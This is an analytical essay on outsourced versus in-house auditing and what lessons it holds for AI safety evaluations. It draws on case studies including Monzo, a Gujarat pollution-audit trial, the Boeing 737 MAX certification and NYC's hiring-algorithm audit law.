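A company without internal audit specialists can find plenty of them at an accounting firm, but frontier AI developers themselves employ many of the people who understand the technology best. Gomez and colleagues expect outside internal audit providers to know less about the technology than the developer's own staff, but more about how to plan, run and report an audit. If executives at AI developers think the way the Australian ones did, they will outsource reviews of governance and security controls more readily than tests of models. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders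 had instead tested models more than they had reviewed those controls. One possible reason is that developers use these outsiders to get a second opinion, or a result that people outside the company will believe, rather than to replace their own expertise. The surveys didn't measure demand for a second opinion or for a credible result.

Some American executives told Widener and Selto that they were comfortable outsourcing because they trusted non-disclosure agreements to protect proprietary information. Such an agreement lets a company sue an accounting firm that leaks its pricing plans. It protects an AI developer's model weights much less, because a court can award damages for a leak but can't retrieve every copy.

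The threat of a lawsuit could improve an outside auditor's work as well as protect secrets. Speklé and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Caplan and Kirschenheiter in which clients can sue an accounting firm that misses a weakness, while an employee has much less to lose. The outside firm therefore works harder, though it may also charge more. In this model, outsourcing becomes more attractive as the potential loss from an undetected weakness grows.

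That would seem to favour outside evaluators for frontier AI, where potential losses are very large. But to win a lawsuit, a client generally has to show that the auditor fell short of what a competent auditor would have done, which is hard when the field has no settled standards. A small non-profit also couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so greater potential damage would give it little extra incentive to be careful. An evaluator's reputation probably matters more than the threat of a lawsuit, but it can suffer only if people learn that the evaluator missed something.

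### How Monzo brought its auditors in-house

The British bank Monzo, a fast-growing technology company, changed its internal audit arrangements over time. It obtained a full banking licence in April 2017 and had 591,000 customers by February 2018. At that point it was outsourcing internal audit to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, according to its *Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2018), a filing that banking rules require.

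Three years later, about five million people had opened an account. Monzo's *Group Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes an internal audit function with an in-house head and a team from KPMG, another accounting firm. The bank planned to employ half the team itself within a year. If that worked as hoped, it would move to a fully in-house team by its 2023 financial year, but keep a budget for outside experts it would be uneconomic to employ permanently. Gomez and colleagues report that the function was largely in-house by 2024.

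This sequence fits the survey evidence on size and frequency. An AI developer could follow the same sequence for its governance and security audits. But it would have more trouble hiring outside specialists with rare skills, because the few who can test for a particular danger may be working for a rival or be too busy when a release is due.

Monzo's *Internal Audit Charter* (2024) sets out how the bank tries to keep its internal auditors independent. The chief internal audit officer reports to the chair of the board's audit committee, who approves the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. The auditors may see all the bank's records, but anyone holding highly confidential material can insist on showing it only to the chief internal audit officer. An AI developer could use a similar rule for its most sensitive research. The chief executive still has some influence, managing the officer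 day to day, recommending the officer's pay and setting work priorities.

The FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct in Britain, can demand an outside review when it is dissatisfied with a bank, however the bank has arranged its internal audit. In August 2020, while KPMG was supplying most of Monzo's internal audit team, the FCA required an independent review of the bank's controls against financial crime. It also stopped Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Monzo repeatedly broke that restriction over the next two years, signing up more than 34,000 such customers, and the FCA later fined it £21 million. These events don't show that outsourcing internal audit, or moving it in-house, caused the failings.

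### Why one firm may not do both audits

Throughout these changes, a third accounting firm, EY, audited Monzo's financial statements and did no other work for the bank in its 2021 financial year. Many companies once used a single firm for both internal and financial audit. In the Australian survey, 75% of the companies that outsourced internal audit gave it to their financial auditor.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of business scandals, and its accompanying rules ended the outsourcing of internal audit to a company's own financial auditor for the companies they covered. Speklé and colleagues summarise the new rules in the US and other countries as still allowing a company to outsource internal audit if it kept overall management of the function and hired someone other than its financial auditor.

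One argument for the bar is that a financial auditor has to decide how far to trust a company's internal controls. If the auditor's firm has also been checking those controls as the internal auditor, it is judging its own work and may be reluctant to find fault.

Another argument is that a client can put more financial pressure on an accounting firm that does both its financial audit and its internal audit. Speklé and colleagues cite an estimate that internal audit could bring a firm up to ten times as much revenue as the annual financial audit. If a firm earns 1 million from a client's financial audit and 10 million from its internal audit, a client unhappy with the firm's findings can threaten 11 million of its income instead of 1 million. This is the pressure DeAngelo described, on a much larger scale. The estimate is an upper limit for the industry's potential revenue, so the pressure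 would have been weaker in most cases.

The best argument against the bar follows from the survey results on specific knowledge, since a financial auditor already knows the company's systems and people and a second firm has to learn them. The combined arrangement was popular in Australia, which suggests that companies saw some advantage in it. They may also have known the risk, as 14 of the 17 outsourcing companies in Jiang and Van Peursem's New Zealand study knew about the independence problem.

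The Australian and New Zealand figures don't show whether combined audits were worse. Finding out would require measuring how effective internal audit is, which Speklé and colleagues expected to be extremely difficult. The surveys therefore give more support to the concern behind the ban than to the ban itself.

A similar rule for AI would stop a firm that helps a developer design its safeguards from evaluating them. The case for this is at least as strong as in accounting, as AI lacks settled standards and the result depends more on the evaluator's judgement. But the rule would also be harder to follow, because a developer looking for someone to test a rare capability may have only one or two candidates, whereas Monzo could turn to three accounting firms. A narrower version might bar evaluators only from judging the safeguards they worked on. Developers would need the same rule for employees,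 since a safety engineer who moves to internal audit could otherwise review controls that she built. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for such moves.

A listed company that uses its own employees for internal audit still has an outside firm auditing its accounts, so investors don't have to rely on the company's employees alone. Where outside safety testing is voluntary, an AI developer that keeps all its checks in-house can leave the public with no outside check. The survey evidence that companies often prefer employees for internal audit is therefore a poor argument for leaving AI safety checks entirely to employees.

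### Managers' own interests

*Politics and Firm Boundaries*, a close study of how managers made outsourcing decisions in the IT department of a large financial services firm, found only a weak link between the characteristics of a piece of work and the decision to outsource it. The qualitative evidence suggested that managers were instead pursuing their own interests within the organisation. The surveys, by contrast, treat outsourcing as a decision that a company makes on the merits.

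This is hard to reconcile with a model that explains 65% of the variation in outsourcing, though less so with one that explains 22%. Part of the difference may come from the method, since a finance chief answering a questionnaire is likely to justify an arrangement by the company's needs, even if it began as a compromise between two departments. But the political study covers IT work at a single firm, while the two surveys cover auditing at 149 companies in total. Both explanations could be partly right, and managers' interests may matter most when the arguments for employees and contractors are closely balanced.

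The head of an AI developer's in-house safety team might oppose an outside evaluation because it threatens the team's budget and standing, or welcome it because executives who have ignored the team's warnings would find an outsider's warnings harder to dismiss. If such interests affect the choice, a developer may change who does its safety checks after a reorganisation or a change of leadership, even though its models, its risks and the available evaluators have not changed.

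## Experiments and field data on auditors who depend on those they audit

Surveys of executives can show which companies hire outside auditors, but checking whether those auditors tell the truth requires repeating their measurements and comparing the results. A team of economists did this in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state, where private auditors report on factory pollution.

### The Gujarat trial

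In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

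*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all privately considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

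The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
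- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited plants in this category, re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

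The clearest sign of false reporting was in the figures for airborne particles from boilers. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, while auditors had reported 7% over it. The re-checks did not bunch just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been running their equipment to pass as cheaply as possible. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors wrote down a passing figure to save the cost of measuring.

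Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The percentages below follow from the trial's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the re-checks' | 35% | 86% |

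The last row is a rough field measure of audit quality as DeAngelo defines it. It is a net figure, since auditors may also have reported some violations that the re-checks didn't find.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the other plants about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, although they had reasons to think those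 readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. Those plants cut pollution because they were the most likely to be penalised. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest evaluation of an AI model may similarly change little if nobody can penalise the developer for a bad result.

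### What the trial can't separate

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if the fee comes from a pool. An auditor who doesn't expect re-checks can take both the higher fee and a bribe. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring has little reason to measure, no matter who assigned them.

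There are some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with plants in the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all the new system's auditors at once, so another change at that time could explain the rise. They also found tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system after their work there was re-checked.

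The trial is therefore weaker evidence for pooled payment alone than it first appears. If a common fund for AI evaluators let developers pick the evaluator, or didn't pay for re-checks, it would use a design that the researchers didn't test and had reasons to doubt.

The old system's results also cast doubt on DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's other clients keep it honest. In Gujarat, the other clients wanted leniency too. They were buying a document for the regulator, so a reputation for strictness could lose an auditor business. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more, however, so the market didn't reward only leniency. A larger client base protects an auditor's independence only if enough of those clients want accurate reports. AI developers seeking credibility with investors or large customers may want accurate reports, but those that only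 need to meet a legal requirement have less reason to.

### Who pays and who comes back

Brands that buy clothes, toys or electronics often require their suppliers' factories to pass audits of working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 of these private audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Auditors also reported fewer violations when members of the team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

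Unlike the Gujarat team, these researchers observed audits that companies had already arranged. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from other suppliers, and a factory may have fixed its problems after an auditor's first visit. The payment result is still in the same direction as the Gujarat trial's, in a different industry and on a much larger scale.

The result for return visits is more surprising, because someone who already knows a factory should be better at finding faults, as the surveys of internal audit would suggest. If part of the effect is real, familiarity reduces auditors' willingness to report faults more than it improves their ability to find them. An earlier summary by Toffel (2015) describes the pattern as applying to individual auditors who had been to the factory before, so an audit firm might reduce the problem by sending different people, without the client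 changing firms. Gujarat's three-year limit on firms had not prevented false reporting, but every new firm there still depended on the plant for its fee.

Bond ratings, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, offer a rare case in which the payer changed while the work stayed the same. Rating agencies used to charge investors, then began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched in 1974, four years after Moody's, so Moody's ratings of the same bonds can serve as a benchmark. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's. The difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees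 or had weaker credit.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compares the same two agencies and finds that issuer-paid ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after the switch. More optimistic ratings also went with higher future profits. The paper attributes this to companies sharing more non-public information with an agency they have a contract with. This is a more favourable explanation than issuers buying better ratings, which the earlier evidence seems to suggest.

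Both findings could be correct. Payment by the issuer might make an agency both more generous and better informed. In DeAngelo's terms, the agency would discover more but be less willing to report bad news. The pattern in S&P's increases fits either explanation, since weak borrowers benefit most from a generous rating but may also be the ones for whom private information matters most. The equivalent in AI would be an evaluator, paid by the developer, who sees unreleased models and internal documents that an unpaid critic never gets.

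Changing the payer can also introduce a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings can be biased towards what the investors want. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating. A government or insurer that pays AI evaluators may also prefer a particular result, so a common fund needs rules that stop its contributors from influencing individual findings.

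### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied bias that is less deliberate than inventing a pollution reading. Their experiments compared participants' public and private judgements when they had clear incentives to be objective. Affiliation with someone who had a stake in the answer affected both. Because the private judgements matched the public ones, the researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

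Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the equivalent process among professionals "moral seduction". They theorize that people are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If they are right, the economic models of collusion leave out an important way for audits to fail. The reward that keeps Tirole's supervisor honest has less effect on someone who has convinced herself that there is no fault.

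Other evidence suggests that this bias is not inevitable. *The impossibility of auditor independence*, a 1997 article by Bazerman and two colleagues, had argued that it was psychologically impossible for auditors working for a client to remain objective. But *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* found that the bias disappeared when participants playing auditors belonged to groups that socially pressured them to conform to group goals. This presumably helps only when the group's goal is accuracy. An evaluator who spends months in a developer's office has colleagues both there and at her own firm, and the experiment doesn't show whose norms she would adopt.

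The Gujarat trial also counts against the strongest version of the 1997 argument, since the same firms reported more truthfully once their incentives changed. But judging whether a model's answers would give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon takes much more interpretation than taking a pollution reading, and two honest experts can disagree about the same transcript. The laboratory results may therefore be a better guide to this part of AI evaluation than the Gujarat results, even though the participants were in an artificial setting and had much less at stake.

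### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies partly on manufacturers' own staff to certify aircraft. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives check on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs meet the agency's rules. They know the aircraft well and work for the company that wants to sell it.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, new flight-control software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The report is therefore not a neutral source, but the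 staff had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews.

The committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, when certification of the 737 MAX was at its height. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also documented four cases in which representatives had failed to serve the FAA's interests:

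- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees worried that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.
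- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing didn't properly address them, and the representative didn't tell the FAA.
- A representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a sensor warning that didn't work, and took no action to inform the FAA.

In these cases, the employees were good at finding problems. The concerns from 2016 closely matched what later caused the crashes. But the information did not reach the regulator. The committee noted that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules, and it considered the test pilot's result a strong argument for a duty to disclose.

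The survey can't establish that fear caused any particular omission. A representative might also have thought a concern was minor, or that a colleague was dealing with it. But the programme was under pressure to stay on schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief engineer restricted stock options after the aircraft's first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

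Speaking up didn't guarantee action either. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, emailed the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to recommend a temporary halt to production, because exhausted workers were making mistakes. By his account, when he later said that the military would stop in such circumstances, he was told that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Production continued to increase. Pierson's concerns were about manufacturing, and the committee's report doesn't establish that manufacturing defects caused the crashes.

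The committee also found that managers at the regulator, the FAA, had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, 43% thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees didn't report safety issues. The committee attributed the FAA's failure to oversee Boeing properly to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. These employees faced pressure even though they worked for the government, because their managers were responsive to Boeing.

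### Losing a client and losing a job

An outside auditor who reports bad news may lose a client, and an in-house auditor may lose a job or a promotion. The in-house auditor usually has more to lose from a single report, because most people have one employer while an audit firm has other clients. But the firm can face pressure from all its clients if they all prefer leniency, as many did in Gujarat.

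The two failures also left different evidence. In Gujarat, some auditors apparently never took the measurements, so nobody had accurate figures until the colleges re-checked. Boeing's employees had the information, and investigators later found much of it in emails and meeting notes. Re-checks therefore suit outside auditors who may not have done the work, while an in-house team needs a protected way to pass on what it knows. An AI developer that uses both in-house and outside auditors would need both remedies.

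This evidence doesn't show whether insiders report a smaller or larger share of problems than outsiders. The Gujarat trial compared two ways of hiring outsiders. Congress investigated Boeing because two of its aircraft had crashed, and nobody counted the faults that Boeing's representatives had reported and the company had fixed.

An auditor's distance from the people who make the sales may matter as much as who employs the auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single credit-rating agency, where the agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented team, which rated them. This modestly supports giving an AI developer's internal auditors a separate reporting line to the board, as Monzo does for its own.

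### Which remedies researchers have tested

Of the remedies here, only the Gujarat package is supported by a randomised trial. The evidence for the others is weaker, and some are supported only by arguments.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Random assignment, a flat fee from a pool and re-checks, with a later accuracy bonus | Randomised trial: false reports of compliance fell by about 80% |
| Accuracy bonus alone | Reported pollution rose when it began, but the trial didn't randomise it separately |
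| Payment by someone other than the audited company | Factory audits found more violations; evidence from bond ratings is mixed |
| Rotation of auditors | Factory auditors reported fewer violations on return visits, but the study didn't test a rotation rule |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Argued for, with a theoretical objection |
| A duty on in-house representatives to inform the regulator | Argued for after the 737 MAX crashes |

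Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to rotate auditors, but the US did not adopt the rule. Disclosure of conflicts of interest has been easier to introduce. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that it could backfire because investors can't accurately adjust for a conflict they read about and the auditor who discloses it may become more biased. They also doubted that stricter accounting standards would help, since very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements.

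Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit a frontier developer better than a new evaluator every year. But the factory audits are a reason to change at least some of the evaluator's staff during a long assignment.

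Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI than re-checks. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, all certified for the same kind of work, and a regulator that could require plants to accept the firm it drew. Few AI evaluators can test a rare capability, so a random draw among them would change little. Re-checking a model test is easier in one respect than re-checking a factory, because a saved version of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The developer would still have to give a second evaluator the same access as the first and accept the added risk of a leak.

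## What existing audit laws for algorithms have produced

Two laws already require companies to buy outside audits of their automated systems. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to assess job candidates, and Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. Neither was written for frontier models, but the results of both can inform proposals for mandatory AI safety audits.

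### New York's rules for hiring software

Since July 2023, an employer in New York City may use an automated tool to assess candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using software with a low one.

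The employer picks the auditor. Auditors don't need the city's approval, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. They can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a significant financial interest in either company, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The guide doesn't list selling the employer other services or auditing it year after year as disqualifying ties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

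### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, meaning the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law covers its own use of a tool, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision.

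*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 public comments on the final draft of the city's rules. Civil society groups warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city did, which left industry with a good deal of control over when an audit is necessary. One hiring platform proposed replacing the independent auditor with an internal team, but the city didn't accept this.

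For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

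These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided it is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. An AI safety law would have the same weakness if it let each developer decide which of its models were risky enough to need an audit.

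### The audits that employers published

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violated the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why.

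An employer has a reason to hide a bad audit because it could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit could cost much more. However, the case they cite, a federal age-discrimination settlement with iTutorGroup, cost $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year. Their argument is stronger if the city rarely fines anyone.

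In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a report can contain dozens of ratios, and the nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine of the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed. At least some employers were willing to publish unflattering figures.

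The audits also had large gaps. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the unknown applicants to one group at a time and recalculated its ratio. Suppose 20 people of unknown sex had also applied for the job in the example above:

- If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.
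- If all 20 were women and the software selected them, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5, and the ratio would rise to 1.

In this worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, but the figure was still 28% when the researchers assigned the unknown applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

Some auditors used invented test data, which New York City allows when there isn't enough real data. One generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Readers can learn little or nothing from such an audit about how the software treats real applicants. An auditor in New York could produce a meaningless result while disclosing exactly how it was done, whereas Gujarat's auditors had to report false readings to make a dirty factory look clean.

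Coverage was also thin. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, while an industry report estimated that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law. But even among employers and vendors that had published a report in 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 report for only 13 of 25, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool is in use.

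### How auditors describe the work

The law had no established profession of algorithm auditors to draw on. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that did algorithmic audits or directly relevant work. They found that algorithmic auditing was poorly defined, which made it hard to verify a company's claim that its product had been audited.

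Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 and found that they still disagreed about who counted as an auditor. Some employers had done early audits in-house, arguing that another department was independent. The city's guide excludes anyone who works for the employer, but nobody had to approve the auditor before the audit began.

Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some also advised clients on fixing the problems they found, while others refused to combine the two roles. Two who helped companies prepare for audits said wider consulting was more lucrative than the audit alone. Two others pointed to the stricter Sarbanes-Oxley rules for financial auditors.

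There was also an argument for a closer relationship, since one auditor had to work with clients on their record-keeping before auditing them properly. Closer work with clients creates a tension between discovering problems and reporting them, which New York's rules leave each auditor to resolve.

The client's data largely determined what an auditor could do and how long the audit took. Most employers lease their software from a vendor, and the law does not require vendors to cooperate. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors sometimes kept auditors from the data they needed. Some clients handed over little data at first and gave full access only after early results pointed to a problem. One client had no records of applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the US population is roughly half male and half female.

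Auditors had considerable freedom once they had the data. One told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, but a reader of the published summary would have trouble telling whether it had happened. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability among the law's challenges. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that has built software to automate these audits.

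A frontier developer builds its own models, so its auditor wouldn't have to negotiate with a separate vendor. But the developer would control even more of the evidence than an employer does. It would hold the model, the test logs and the records of its own decisions, and an auditor would struggle to notice what the developer had left out.

### What happened when the state checked the city

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how this system worked from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the review, reports that 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right agency.

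The agency had examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference. According to the review, the agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. A law that relies on outside auditors therefore still needs officials who can judge the quality of an audit.

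The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement, as did DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both firms have an interest in that prediction, because DLA Piper sells legal advice and DCI had carried out about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

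DLA Piper also suggested that employers work with outside lawyers on a "privileged review" of their existing audits. Legal privilege can keep such a review confidential, so an employer could find and fix problems without disclosing them publicly. Stricter enforcement may therefore lead both to better audits and to more checking that stays confidential.

### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act leaves less to the audited company's discretion. It requires an independent audit at least once a year, as *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains. The duty applies to services that the EU has designated as very large, so a platform can't avoid it by describing its software differently. The auditor assesses whether the company complies with all of the Act's obligations, and must do so with "a reasonable level of assurance", a phrase that *Law and the Emerging Political Economy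 of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes from the rules. In financial auditing, reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the Act's requirements for the audit report, which must include the main findings, a list of outsiders the auditor consulted, and one of three opinions.

| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
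|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | The employer | The EU, by designating platforms |
| What the auditor must check | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Compliance with all the Act's obligations |
| Required verdict | None | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| After a poor result | The law requires no specific action | The auditor recommends measures and a timeframe |

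Large accounting firms won prominent contracts in the first round of European audits, whose reports came out in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY's reports on Google Search and Pinterest. In New York, the most common auditors were Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI. Groves and colleagues noted that the consulting firms offering audits under the European law weren't doing any under the New York one.

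DeAngelo's reasoning implies that a firm as large as EY should be harder to pressure than a specialist with a few clients. But Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, so it could take two of these audits elsewhere if it were dissatisfied. EY's size also doesn't guarantee that it understands recommendation algorithms as well as it understands financial controls.

Under the Act, platforms assess the risks their services create themselves and must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. An outside auditor then checks whether they met their obligations. This resembles financial reporting, where a company prepares its own accounts before an auditor examines them. The arrangement draws on insiders' knowledge, but a company that frames a risk too narrowly may also narrow what its auditor looks at. The public sees even less, since platforms can redact the reports they publish.

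The Act also has a separate procedure that gives researchers access to platform data, so people the platform didn't hire can study the same systems as its auditors. Britain's Online Safety Act provides for a "skilled person's report", which can help the regulator, Ofcom, investigate a possible failure to comply. Because the report is meant to answer the regulator's questions, it is harder for a company to steer the auditor towards easy ones.

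### What defenders of the mandate reply

Few people defend Local Law 144 as it stands. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that helped run the interviews, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer. One interviewee was more forgiving, calling the law "the first pancake", meaning a poor first attempt that makes later ones better.

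Some evidence supports this view. Another interviewee said that audits had given clients a single document describing their AI system and a better vocabulary for discussing it. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues thought the law's most likely benefit was making employers measure their tools' results and ask whether they needed the tools at all. One employer told them it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York. This may not help applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law doesn't require audits of them.

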